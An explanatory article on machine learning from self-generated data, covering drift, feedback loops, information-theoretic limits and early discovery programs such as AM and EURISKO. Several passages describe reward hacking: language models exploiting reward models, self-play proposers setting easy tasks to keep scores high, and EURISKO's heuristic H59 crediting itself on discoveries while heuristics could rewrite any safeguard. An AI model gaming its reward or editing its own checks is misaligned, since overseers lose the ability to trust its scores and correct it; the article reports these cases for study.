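# Machine learning from self-generated data: drift, feedback loops and the need for prior knowledge

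## What does it mean for a machine to learn from data it generates itself?

Self-generated data are training examples, tasks or labels that come from the system being trained or from an earlier version of it. Most machine-learning systems learn from examples that people or the world supply, such as captioned photographs, weather records and text from the web, but some produce part of their training data themselves. For example, a chess program plays against a copy of itself and trains on the games, or a language model writes practice problems, answers them and trains on the answers.

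Training a model on data it generates itself is appealing partly because expert-written examples are expensive. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) add in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* that once a model performs about as well as its human teachers, their corrections may carry too little information to improve it. But an old claim holds that systems that teach themselves drift from their task unless someone supplies foundational knowledge in advance. A single small example can illustrate most of the terms needed to judge that claim.

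### The loop and its four parts

A small language model practising addition might write "47 + 85" and answer "132". A calculator confirms the answer, and training then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers in the network that determine its output) so that "132" becomes more likely after "47 + 85". This loop has a source of examples, a source of target answers, a way to judge those answers, and a way to update the model.

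The loop can still run without the calculator to check the answers. Every answer may go into the training set, or the model may answer each question twice and only matching answers go in. A pseudo-label is an answer that a model produces and that training then treats as correct. The loop is closed when the data, the targets and the judgement all come from the model.

The main families of self-teaching fill the four places differently:

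| | Examples | Targets | Judge | Usual update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training | people or a script | the model's pseudo-labels | a filter, a vote, or nothing | prediction |
| Self-play | games against itself | stronger moves, final results | the rules of the game | reinforcement learning |
| Synthetic text | the model's own writing | the same text, word by word | a quality filter, or nothing | prediction |
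| Self-set problems | the model as proposer | the model as solver | program execution, a vote, or the model | reinforcement learning |

For what follows, the most important feature of these systems is what judges the model's output, and the usual labels don't specify it. Yang and colleagues count a system as self-improving if its loop runs without people, even when separate verifiers or teacher models take part. The term therefore covers both a model whose output is tested by a proof checker and a model that is the only judge of its own output. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes the common pattern as generate-then-filter: the model produces several candidates, and a filter selects which ones become training data. The filter may be a known final answer, a majority vote or the model itself. When the model is the filter, its systematic biases may grow, according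 to the survey.

### Prediction, reward and the cost of straying

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Training by prediction adjusts the model to reduce its loss on existing text. The loss for each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. The loss is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01. It measures only agreement with the training text, so if the text contains the error "47 + 85 = 122", training makes 122 more likely.

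Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example of how a model behaves when it is trained only to continue text. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied the right name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and produce scraps of web pages.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from a score instead of a text to copy. It tries something and receives a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A system's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action in a given situation. Zhang and Parkes (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, apply the term to language models, where the policy is the model's distribution over next tokens and the situation is the text so far. For the addition model, the reward could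 be 1 when its answer matches the calculator's and 0 otherwise. Few tasks have answers that a calculator can check, so engineers often train a second network, a reward model, to predict which responses people prefer. Lambert calls that kind of signal a proxy at best.

Because the proxy has errors, engineers usually add a penalty for moving far from a reference model, typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. With $\pi$ for the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference and $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, training maximises

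$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is large when the policy often gives responses that the reference model rarely gives, and $\beta$ controls how strongly it is penalized. The best policy under this objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model answers 132 a fifth of the time and 122 otherwise, and the reward is 1 for 132 and 0 for 122. The best policy then answers 132 about 40% of the time with $\beta=1$ and about 93% of the time with $\beta=0.25$.

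*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reference as a prior over reasonable responses, which reinforcement learning shifts towards responses with higher reward. A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero. So the penalty preserves what earlier training put into the model, good and bad, without checking it. If the reference and the reward both favour 122, the formula makes it even more likely.

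### Where prior knowledge sits

Prior knowledge here means whatever shapes learning before the self-generated data arrive. Some of it is in the architecture and the learning rule, which favour certain patterns before any training. For example, researchers who wanted transformers, the network design behind current language models, to add longer numbers have often redesigned how the network encodes position.

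Rules and simulators are another source of prior knowledge. Zhang and Parkes point out that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, needed a perfect simulator of each game. The rules in such a simulator define the legal moves and determine who has won. The calculator likewise encodes the rules of arithmetic, though the model receives only its judgments of whether answers are correct.

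Seed data, the examples that start the loop, contain knowledge in their form as well as their content. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on two million correct sums and then on its own answers to steadily longer ones. They wrote the digits backwards, units first, so that each step of the addition needed only a small, fixed part of the input. A model that started from sums of up to 16 digits reached near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits, with no filter on its answers. When the digits were in the ordinary order and training started from 10 digits, an unfiltered run began to deteriorate after a few rounds. The reversed notation, which people chose, apparently replaced much of the filtering that the model's answers would otherwise have needed.

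Seeds also steer what a system generates. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had language models write 1,000 queries under each of several conditions. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct kinds of item in a set. Without seeds, different models produced markedly different queries, and the two most varied sets scored 12.0 and 11.1. Prompts that drew on a whole pool of seed tasks brought the score to 29.1, above the pool's own 20.0. The score measures only variety, so it does not show that the extra queries are worth training on.

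Prior knowledge can also come from pretrained weights. Lee and colleagues repeated the backwards addition experiment with Llama models of one and three billion parameters, which reached longer sums in fewer rounds than a 14-million-parameter model trained from scratch. The pretrained models were also far larger, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of size.

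Network design and game rules are engineered priors, which people write into the system. Pretrained weights are a learned prior, which comes from earlier training. Seed data can be either kind.

### How a self-teaching system drifts

Drift is movement away from the intended task as training repeats, and it comes in three kinds that need different remedies.

A system that learns from its own output can lose variety. Someone who picks this month's restaurants only from those they visited last month will have fewer to choose from over time, because any restaurant they skip for a month is excluded from then on. In the addition loop, sums with long chains of carries might become rare and then disappear. In generative models that train on earlier models' output, this loss of rare cases is part of what researchers call model collapse.

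Errors can also grow. A carpenter who measures each shelf against the last one cut, instead of the first, carries every small error into the next shelf. Zhang and Parkes call the machine version "error avalanching", in which a wrong answer enters the training data, the next model reproduces it, and harder problems build on it. Agreement between answers does not reliably prevent this. Yu and colleagues warn that using a majority vote as the reward can reinforce answers that are consistent but wrong.

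A system can also maximise its reward instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Call centre staff who are paid for each call closed will keep calls short, even when the caller's problem isn't solved. According to *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a language model's policy drifts towards poor or unnatural text that the reward model scores highly, and a penalty for moving away from the reference model helps to prevent this.

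Checking answers with a perfect calculator keeps wrong ones out of the data, but it doesn't improve the choice of questions. If the addition model sets its own sums and gets a point for each correct answer, it can get full marks forever by repeating "1 + 1". Yu and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem in language-model self-play, in which the proposer keeps setting the kinds of tasks the solver has already mastered, so pass rates stay high while the gains shrink.

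### Imitation, outside judgement and explicit hypotheses

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) distinguish three kinds of loop by what makes the next model better rather than merely different.

In a closed distributional loop, the current model generates the examples and its successor trains to match them. Write $Q$ for the distribution of the current model's outputs and $R$ for the successor's. The successor's expected prediction loss is

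$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}\left[-\log R(X)\right]=H(Q)+D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R).$$

The entropy $H(Q)$ does not depend on $R$, and the divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when $R=Q$, so the best possible successor is a copy of the original model. If the model answers 132 four times in five and 122 otherwise, perfect training gives a new model that gives the same answers with the same probabilities. Training on a finite sample will produce a model that differs from the original, but nothing steers those differences toward better answers.

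In an externally evaluated loop, a model can generate nearly all its own training data, as long as something independent selects among the results. A calculator can do this for sums, the rules of the game for chess, and a proof checker for mathematics. Zenil and colleagues stress that the outside element doesn't have to be human text or human supervision. It can be a sensor reading or a failed experiment, and the share of human-written data can approach zero without cutting the loop off from outside information.

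A mechanism-seeking loop goes further: the system builds an explicit hypothesis, derives consequences that its training examples did not contain, and tests them. For addition, it might write a short program that adds column by column with a carry, run it on 40-digit numbers and compare the results with a calculator's. Zenil and colleagues define such a loop by what the system does, so a neural network that does these things qualifies.

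The copying argument is exact, but it covers only models that imitate their own raw output. Many loops without an outside check instead give the model extra steps to work through a problem and then train it to produce the result directly, or they discard answers on which several attempts disagree. The training target is then no longer $Q$, and whether the new target is better has to be tested by experiment.

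### Addition with the calculator switched off

Zhang and Parkes ran an experiment close to the example above. They started from ByT5, a pretrained language model with 582 million parameters that was poor at addition, and trained it on correct sums of up to 6 digits. For sums of 7 or more digits, a script still picked the numbers, but the model produced every answer. It shortened each sum one digit at a time, guessed the full result after each of five such steps, and took the majority guess as its answer. The model then solved $b+a$ as well as $a+b$, and the procedure discarded any pair whose answers differed. Training on the remaining sums taught the model to answer without the steps.

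The loop worked up to 28-digit sums and failed at 29. The final model scored at least 98% at every length up to 29 digits, 88% at 30, 2% at 34 and zero from 35 on. This is good evidence that a loop with no outside check on its answers can improve a model for over twenty rounds, at least where hard problems break down into easy ones. It is also evidence that errors eventually stopped the improvement. The test on $a+b$ and $b+a$ uses no correct answers, but it relies on a fact about addition that the researchers put in by hand.

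The same point applies to the filters in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Their ordinary-order runs collapsed without filtering. When they discarded answers that were much shorter than the longest answer in the batch, accuracy stayed above 98% up to 70 digits. The filter doesn't use the correct answers when it runs, but the researchers chose it after comparing the model's mistakes with the correct answers and noticing that wrong answers tended to be too short.

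They also compared an outside verifier with a vote for finding the shortest path through a maze. The verifier checked that each move was legal and that the path ended in the right place. Keeping only paths on which three separately trained models agreed worked about as well. In multiplication, five models averaged 31% accuracy on one set of problems just beyond their training, but where at least four agreed, the answers were right 93.3% of the time. Voting helps here because separately trained models make different mistakes, but it would not catch a mistake that they share.

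A model can keep learning despite some errors in the data it generates. Lee and colleagues found that models repeated the wrong answers in their training data, and did so more with further rounds, but still learned to add longer numbers. Accuracy crashed only when the share of errors passed a threshold, and the model tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after 5.

### The claim in its weak and strong forms

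"Foundational knowledge" can mean at least three things: facts, biases and external checks. For the addition model, an example of a fact is that 47 + 85 = 132. A preference for rules that treat every column alike is a bias, in the neutral sense of favouring some hypotheses over others. The calculator is an external check because it tests correctness and the model does not control it. A system could have any one of these without the others.

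The weak form of the claim is that a self-teaching system needs some bias and some external check to keep improving at the intended task. It does not specify where either comes from. The addition experiments already cast some doubt on the need for an external check, since models improved for many rounds using self-consistency alone. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats this need as a matter of degree, examining when a model's own verification is sufficient and when it helps to add an oracle, a source of known correct answers.

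The strong form of the claim is that people must supply foundational knowledge (facts, rules or concepts) before a system starts to teach itself. A system that began with a general learning method and discovered the rest through experiment would count against this claim. Pretrained language models are harder to classify. Nobody wrote the rules of addition into their weights by hand, but the models were trained on text written mostly by people. Much of the dispute depends on whether that text counts as human-supplied knowledge.

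## Why would a self-teaching system need knowledge supplied in advance?

The oldest formal argument for the claim applies to all learning, whether or not the system produces its own data. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* that a learner without bias cannot generalise. It can repeat the cases it has seen, but it has no grounds for an answer on any other case. The argument relies on counting and can be checked with a small example.

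### Eight cases and 256 rules

In binary addition, each column has three inputs, which are its two digits and the carry from the column to the right. Each input is 0 or 1, so there are $2^3=8$ possible cases. The learner has to work out which cases produce a carry into the next column. A candidate rule assigns yes or no to each of the eight cases, so there are $2^8=256$ candidates. The correct rule is to carry when at least two of the three inputs are 1.

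Suppose a teacher labels four cases, writing the two digits first and the incoming carry last: 000 no, 001 no, 011 yes, 111 yes. These labels leave $2^4=16$ possible rules, one for each way of filling in the other four cases. For each unseen case (010, 100, 101 and 110), eight of these rules give yes and eight give no, so a learner that treats the rules alike has learned nothing about any of them. More labels don't help, because even after seven, two rules remain and they disagree on the eighth case.

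A bias lets the learner choose among the rules that fit the labels equally well. Suppose it considers only rules that depend solely on how many of the inputs are 1. There are 16 such rules, and because the four labels cover all four possible counts, only the correct one fits them all. The learner now gets every unseen case right because of a restriction that didn't come from the labels.

The unbiased learner would not have benefited from labelling its own cases. If it guesses "yes" for 110 and adds the guess to its training set, it reduces the remaining rules from sixteen to eight. But the guess was random, so there is only a 50% chance that the correct rule is among those eight.

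### When all worlds count equally

The restriction worked because carrying doesn't depend on the order of the digits. If the true rule were "yes whenever the first digit is 1", the teacher's four labels would be no, no, no and yes. The order-blind learner would conclude that only three 1s give a yes, and it would be wrong on three of the four unseen cases (100, 101 and 110).

David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem generalizes this trade-off. It shows that all learners have the same average error on unseen cases when the average is taken over all possible target rules, weighted equally. For noiseless yes/no labels, that average is 50%. A learner that does better than this on some rules must therefore do worse on others. The result depends on the equal weighting, which is a very strong assumption.

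The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Fewer than one string in $2^c$ has a program at least $c$ bits shorter than the string itself (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*). For $c=10$, that is fewer than one in a thousand. If all worlds count equally, almost all of them contain data that look like noise, from which no method learns anything.

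According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), highly complex objects are extremely rare in practice, and real learning problems share a lot of structure that the biases of neural networks fit well. The paper also points to universal learners, which favour whichever labelling has the shortest program. That preference is enough for learning when the data are themselves simple.

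If this reply is right, a learner still needs a bias, but the bias can contain very little knowledge. A preference for short programs includes no arithmetic and no facts about particular subjects. It isn't entirely neutral, though, because "short" depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the Kolmogorov complexity of every string by at most a fixed constant, but Zenil and colleagues point out that the constant can matter for short objects. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, so any real learner has to approximate it.

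Zenil and colleagues asked 26 language models to predict sequences of digits and compared each model with a simple code that only counts how often each digit has appeared. An ideal predictor that averages over many rules, gives shorter rules more weight and reserves a tenth of the weight for the counting code would never do worse than that code by more than $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits. Every model exceeded this limit on its worst sequence, trailing the code by 4.5 to 128 bits, with a median of 36.5. This is decent evidence that language models lack the guarantees of a universal learner, but weak evidence about whether they prefer simple rules, because the test used one artificial family of sequences and ignored any probability the models gave to anything other than the digits (up to 83% for one model).

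### Why imitation has no direction

Mitchell and Wolpert leave open where the examples come from. When a model with output distribution $Q$ supplies them to a successor with distribution $R$, the successor's loss is, as before, the fixed entropy $H(Q)$ plus the divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R)$. The logarithm is concave, so

$$-D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R)=\mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\log\frac{R}{Q}\right]\le\log\mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\frac{R}{Q}\right]\le 0.$$

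The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only for an exact copy.

The model answers 47 + 85 with 132 four times in five and with 122 otherwise. A successor that copies it exactly has an expected loss of 0.500. A better successor, right 90% of the time, has a loss of 0.545, and a worse one, right 70% of the time, has a loss of 0.526. Any change therefore raises the loss, and here the improvement raises it more than the decline does. A successor that was always right would have an infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to an answer that appears in a fifth of its training data. With finite samples, rare outputs also tend to disappear by chance over many rounds.

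A steady supply of real data changes this. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, the first version of the paper by Zenil and colleagues, considers a training mixture with a share $\alpha$ of real data from a distribution $P$:

$$Q_{t+1}=\alpha P+(1-\alpha)Q_t.$$

If each model can represent the mixture exactly, the gap between model and reality is multiplied by $1-\alpha$ each round. With $\alpha=0.1$ and correct sums as the real data, the addition model's error rate falls from 20% to about 2% after 22 rounds. With $\alpha=0$, the mixture contains no real data to correct the model's errors.

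All this concerns raw imitation. We need a more general result to find out what a system could achieve by filtering its output or working through extra steps.

### What processing cannot add

Mutual information, $I(M;X)$, is the number of bits by which seeing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $M$ on average. Let $M$ be some feature of the world, $X$ the data someone has collected about it, and $Y$ anything that a computer produces from $X$ alone, with or without random numbers. The data-processing inequality is

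$$I(M;Y)\le I(M;X).$$

If someone tosses a coin and a witness who is right 80% of the time reports heads, the report carries about 0.28 bits of information about the toss. A language model could turn that report into a thousand newspaper articles stating that the coin landed heads, but together they would carry no more information about the toss than the report. A second witness who watched the toss independently, and is also right 80% of the time, would add information. When two such witnesses agree, they are right about 94% of the time.

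So a model cannot learn the result of an experiment by generating, filtering and retraining on data that have no bearing on that result; it needs new information from the outside world. The inequality applies only when $Y$ depends on $M$ solely through $X$, and a measurement made during training links them in a second way. The inequality therefore doesn't limit systems that run experiments, and it doesn't require the information to be supplied before training starts.

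### What computation can add

The rules of Go fit on a page, and in principle they determine the best move in every position, because the game is finite and both players see the whole board. By Shannon's measure, the best move therefore contains no information beyond the rules and the position. Someone who has just read the rules still plays badly, but AlphaZero became superhuman after starting with the rules and no human games.

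Finzi and colleagues treat AlphaZero as a puzzle for information theory. Its weights hold megabytes of learned content about openings, tactics and strategy, but classical measures count almost none of it as information. They argue that this is because those measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out every consequence of the rules from the rules alone. Any real observer has limited computing power, so computation can give it usable information that the inputs only implied.

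They propose a measure called epiplexity (from "epistemic complexity") to capture this. Consider all programs that can generate data like $X$, and assign probabilities to such data, within a time limit $T$. Let $P^*$ be the program that minimises

$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. The epiplexity is the length of $P^*$, which measures the structure that an observer with that time limit can extract. The second term, evaluated at $P^*$, measures what still looks random to that observer. Fair coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because no program does better than the trivial one that treats all outcomes as equally likely. A string that repeats 01 has little of either kind of information.

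One experiment used cellular automata to test whether computation can produce learnable structure. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depended only on itself and its two neighbours. Language models were trained to predict the row 48 steps after a given starting row. Under rule 15, which behaves periodically, the models quickly learned everything there was to learn. Under rule 30, which is chaotic, they made no progress. Under rule 54, which produces patterns that move and collide, the loss kept falling slowly and the measured epiplexity was much higher. The three rules are about equally short and took equal computation to run, so a tiny program can generate either a lot of learnable structure or none.

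Other experiments in the paper suggest that a model trained by prediction can do more than match the process that produced its data. A mystery writer can pick the culprit before writing the clues, but a reader has to infer the culprit from them. Finzi and colleagues built a simple version of this with sequences of eight symbols, each generated from a random table of transition probabilities, and hid part of the table from the model. The generator only had to look up the table, while the model learned both to do that and to estimate the hidden entries from the sequence so far.

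But as measured by epiplexity, a model's own raw output contains almost no new structure for that model to learn. The model is already a program that generates and scores that output within the time limit, so given the model, the shortest useful program is "run the model". *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, similarly argues that simulated data can lose their learnable structure for a learner that has the simulator's code. A model's output can still contain something for its successor to learn if the model uses more computation on an answer than the successor is allowed. For example, Zhang and Parkes's addition model worked through long sums digit by digit and then trained to give the results directly. Its earlier skills implied those results, but it could not produce them in one step.

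The structure is also not guaranteed to be useful for the intended task, as Finzi and colleagues stress, though they have some evidence that it can be. They trained models on chess games written with either the moves first or the final board first. The board-first order had higher epiplexity, and models trained on it did about as well on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging who was ahead. This is one comparison in one game, so it doesn't establish much about other domains.

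### More search with the same observations

Zenil and colleagues make a similar point about search. Write $|p|$ for the length of a program in bits, and suppose a learner can consider only programs of at most $L$ bits that produce their output within $T$ steps. The total weight of the programs that explain an observation $x$ is then

$$m_{L,T}(x)=\sum_{\substack{|p|\le L\\ p\text{ outputs }x\text{ within }T\text{ steps}}}2^{-|p|}.$$

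Raising either limit can add programs to the sum and never removes any. In a small example language, a program that repeats one symbol takes 3.58 bits, one that repeats a pair takes 6.17 and one that repeats a triple takes 8.34. A learner with an 8-bit limit therefore has no program that produces 012012012. Raising the limit to 9 bits adds the program "repeat 012", which lets the learner predict the next symbol without seeing any new data.

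The test used 48 hidden rules, each of which generated a sequence of bits. The learners saw 16 bits and had to predict the next 64. At the largest search budget, a plain average over all the rules that fitted the 16 bits was right 75% of the time, compared with 65% for a version that gave shorter programs more weight and 54% for a small transformer trained on the same bits. The gap shows that search can help when the observations stay fixed, but the comparison favours search. The hidden rules came from the same four families that the search covered, which is a strong engineered prior, and the transformer had only 16 bits to train on. The plain average also did better than the preference for short programs, so most of the benefit in this test seems to have come from restricting the search to the right families.

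In a second experiment, the learners started from eight bits and went through 14 rounds of updates. One learner added its own predictions to its evidence, and its accuracy stayed at about 54%. Another received the true value of one randomly chosen bit per round and reached 99%. Both agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so internal consistency did not show which one was improving. However, the "verifier" revealed correct bits instead of only grading guesses, so the experiment compares a learner that gets more data with one that doesn't. The data-processing inequality already predicts that the learner with more data will do better.

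### Schaul's three conditions

These results give limits, but they don't give a recipe. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, approaches the problem from the other side and asks what would be enough for a system to keep improving after all outside input stops. An observer outside the system judges its performance, and those judgements cannot get back in, so the system needs some internal stand-in for them. Schaul argues that it can then master any desired capability under three conditions:

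- **Feedback:** the internal signal must be informative enough to learn from and must stay aligned with what the observer wants.
- **Coverage:** the system must keep generating data across everything the observer cares about. Good feedback doesn't ensure this, because a reward for the best behaviour has no effect if the system never tries that behaviour.
- **Capacity:** the system needs enough memory and computation, which Schaul regards as possibly a temporary obstacle.

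Schaul's example is a system that contains a proof checker, a collection of conjectures and a model that earns a point for each new verified proof of a statement in the collection. The model can also store lemmas for later use. An observer cares only about whether the system ever proves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, and the stored lemmas might eventually make that possible. The system is closed, meaning that nothing enters from outside, but the model doesn't control the proof checker, so its proofs are still checked independently. Schaul concedes that mathematics therefore avoids most of the difficulty with feedback.

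The difficulty is much greater in ordinary language, and Schaul concludes that no method then in use for training language models met the feedback condition. Predicting the next word is grounded in real text but poorly aligned with what people use models for. Human preferences are aligned by definition, but they come from outside the system. A reward model that learns those preferences can run inside the system, but the system can learn to exploit it. Schaul suggests having models play many narrow language games, each with its own reliable score, while a separate critic decides which games are worth playing. This may make alignment easier because the critic judges whole games rather than single answers, but someone still has to ensure that the critic judges them well.

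*Boundless Socratic Learning* is a position paper with no experiments. Its claim that a system can succeed with the right feedback, full coverage and unlimited resources is close to true by definition, because such a system has few ways left to fail. The conditions are more useful as a list of what must be in place at the start. A system can use feedback to correct its behaviour, but it cannot correct the feedback itself. Coverage may also depend on how the system begins, because a model needs some initial inputs before it can produce its own.

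### From impossibility to a narrower thesis

The first version of Zenil's paper, from January 2026, made a much stronger claim. It presented a proof that models of any architecture must degenerate as the share of real data in their training goes to zero, and it described real data as permanently necessary. But the proof assumed that each model imitates a finite sample of its predecessor's output and has enough capacity to overfit that sample. An informal remark then extended the conclusion to reinforcement learning with learned or approximate verifiers, which updates models differently.

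In the current version, Zenil and colleagues drop the universal claim. They treat collapse as only one possible outcome of imitating finite samples, and accept that any system with tools, rewards or outside evidence needs its own analysis. They still argue that generating text and retraining on it does not by itself amount to self-improvement. They say a system would count against their position if it kept making externally verified discoveries across changing domains while only matching distributions, with no independent evaluation and nothing equivalent to building and testing explicit hypotheses.

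Both versions recommend methods that Zenil has helped develop over many years. The main one, the Coding Theorem Method, estimates which outputs are simple by running many small programs and counting how often each output appears. The first version claimed that a preference for simple programs lets a learner escape the data-processing inequality. The current version no longer treats these methods as exceptions, which is surely right, since the preference is an extra input to the learner. In the test with the 48 hidden rules, a predictor based on one of the methods was right 64% of the time, compared with 75% for the plain average. Zenil and colleagues accept that their results do not show that any one measure of simplicity is best.

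### How much the arguments prove

The arguments support the weak form of the claim, but the support is stronger for the need for bias than for the need for an external check. Mitchell's counting argument proves that a learner needs some bias. The case for an external check is conclusive only where the task depends on facts that the existing data don't settle. Where the answers follow from rules or skills the system already has, extra computation may be enough, at least for a while.

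These arguments don't show that people must supply the knowledge before self-teaching begins. A system can get facts later, from a sensor or an experiment, and it can get a bias from earlier training. A pretrained model might well prefer order-blind rules for binary addition even though nobody wrote that preference into it. Mitchell's argument applies to that earlier training too, so some bias has to exist before any learning happens, but it could be as general as a preference for short programs. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this minimum by training two models from random weights on no human data, though the researchers still supply a universal computer and a starting preference for short programs.

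## What did the early self-teaching programs show?

Self-teaching programs are older than most of these arguments, and their builders supplied much more than a preference for short programs. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that improved by playing against a fixed copy of itself. It rated each position with a weighted sum,

$$V=w_1f_1+w_2f_2+\dots+w_nf_n,$$

in which each $f$ measured a feature of the board, such as the lead in pieces. Learning adjusted the weights. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that 8 to 10 hours of play could make such a program better than its author. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and a list of features that might matter, but not their weights, or even whether each feature was good or bad. The program could not invent a kind of feature that he had left out.

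IBM exaggerated the importance of the program's 1962 win over Robert Nealey. The company's newsletter called him a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. According to *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Nealey's tournament results never justified his reputation, and he did not win the state title until 1966.

### AM and the supply of good ideas

A checkers program can learn from the result of each game, but mathematical research has no equivalent result, so a program that explores mathematics needs some other way to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. In his Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM*, Lenat (1976) described a program that made these judgments using about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. It started with 115 concepts from set theory. Each concept was a form with about 25 blanks for things like its definition, examples and worth. Most of the blanks were empty at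 the start, and each new concept added more to fill. The program kept a list of possible tasks, with reasons for each, and repeatedly carried out the task with the best reasons.

One of AM's early tasks was to find examples of equal sets. It found very few, so it applied a heuristic of trying a weaker test when ten times as many cases fail as pass. The weaker test was "has the same length as", a first step towards the idea of number. For any function whose outputs have an order, another heuristic collected the inputs that gave extreme outputs. For the function "divisors of $n$", ordered by the number of divisors, this picks out the numbers with very few divisors, the primes, and those with unusually many.

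AM reached multiplication and factors by steps like these, and it produced the conjecture that every whole number has a unique factorization into primes. Lenat had not designed it to prove anything, and it didn't. He reported that it found no previously unknown mathematics on its own.

AM eventually found fewer worthwhile concepts. Lenat first blamed a shortage of heuristics, since AM could not produce new ones for the new fields it reached. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat added an explanation that gave the heuristics less credit. AM stored each concept as a short program in Lisp, a programming language with deep ties to mathematics, and it made new concepts by editing those programs. For example, swapping "set" for "list" in the definition "a set whose members are all sets" gives another concept that makes sense. Many basic mathematical ideas are short in Lisp, so a small edit to one often produced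 another. As AM built on its own results, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same edits succeeded much less often.

Lisp was therefore an engineered prior, though Lenat had not counted it as one. It strongly biased AM towards sensible mathematics, but only while the definitions stayed short.

### EURISKO and heuristics that rewrite heuristics

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, treated heuristics as concepts, so that one heuristic could test and rewrite another. The early results were terrible because a heuristic's condition and action could each fill more than a page of Lisp, and edits to code that long almost always broke it. Over about six years, Lenat split the heuristics into many small labelled parts, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Edits then began to produce useful rules again.

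In one run, EURISKO tried to generalize a successful heuristic by changing "and" to "or" in the test for when the heuristic might be relevant. The new version passed that test more often but was no more often relevant. EURISKO deleted the new version and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. Two of those rules survived in some form.

EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players design fleets under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat supplied a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. The program simulated battles between variants and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. The resulting fleet of 96 ships won the 1981 US national tournament. The organizers changed the rules, and a very different EURISKO fleet won in 1982.

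Many of the winning designs exploited loopholes. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat acknowledged that most such findings had little to do with real fleets, but he was trying to win the tournament. The simulator was a good external check for that purpose, though it would have been a bad one for naval design.

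EURISKO also found a loophole in its own scoring. Each heuristic had a worth on a scale up to about 1,000, and one called H59 quickly reached 999. Lenat's team found that when a highly rated conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This is an early documented case of reward hacking, which also occurs in present-day models. It was hard to fix because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard. The team finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the system could not modify it.

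EURISKO spent about 1,300 hours of computing time on the fleets, and Lenat stepped in roughly every 12 hours to remove heuristics he thought were wrong and reward those he liked. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to the program. The tournament results are therefore good evidence of what a person and a program could do together, but much weaker evidence of what EURISKO could do alone.

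The results in mathematics were weaker. After about 500 hours, EURISKO had examined a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them as interesting, and Lenat agreed. But it produced no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that the field might be too well explored, or that he had organized its concepts too rigidly. He also noted that a program experimenting in a simulation of Newton's physics may find Newton's laws but won't find Einstein's. This limit is consistent with the data-processing inequality.

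### Disagreement over what made AM work

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown argued that AM owed much of its success to the fit between Lisp and mathematics. On this view, a discovery program needs a notation in which small changes to an expression produce sensible changes in its meaning. Ken Haase, who worked on a later discovery program called CYRANO, came to a similar view. In *Discovery Systems*, he also observed that AM's apparent promise "was not borne out".

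Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, had the more basic complaint that it was hard to tell from the published account how AM worked. They called its techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance. Lenat accepted much of this. He explained that he had combined some of the 243 published rules in the code, so the program had about 150 separate rules, some of them very big. He maintained that he had described the control structure correctly but agreed that he had not described the rules in enough detail.

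Lenat put much of his own prior knowledge into AM's rules. If the rules contained more than their published descriptions showed, AM started with more help than readers knew, and its discoveries are weaker evidence of what self-teaching can do.

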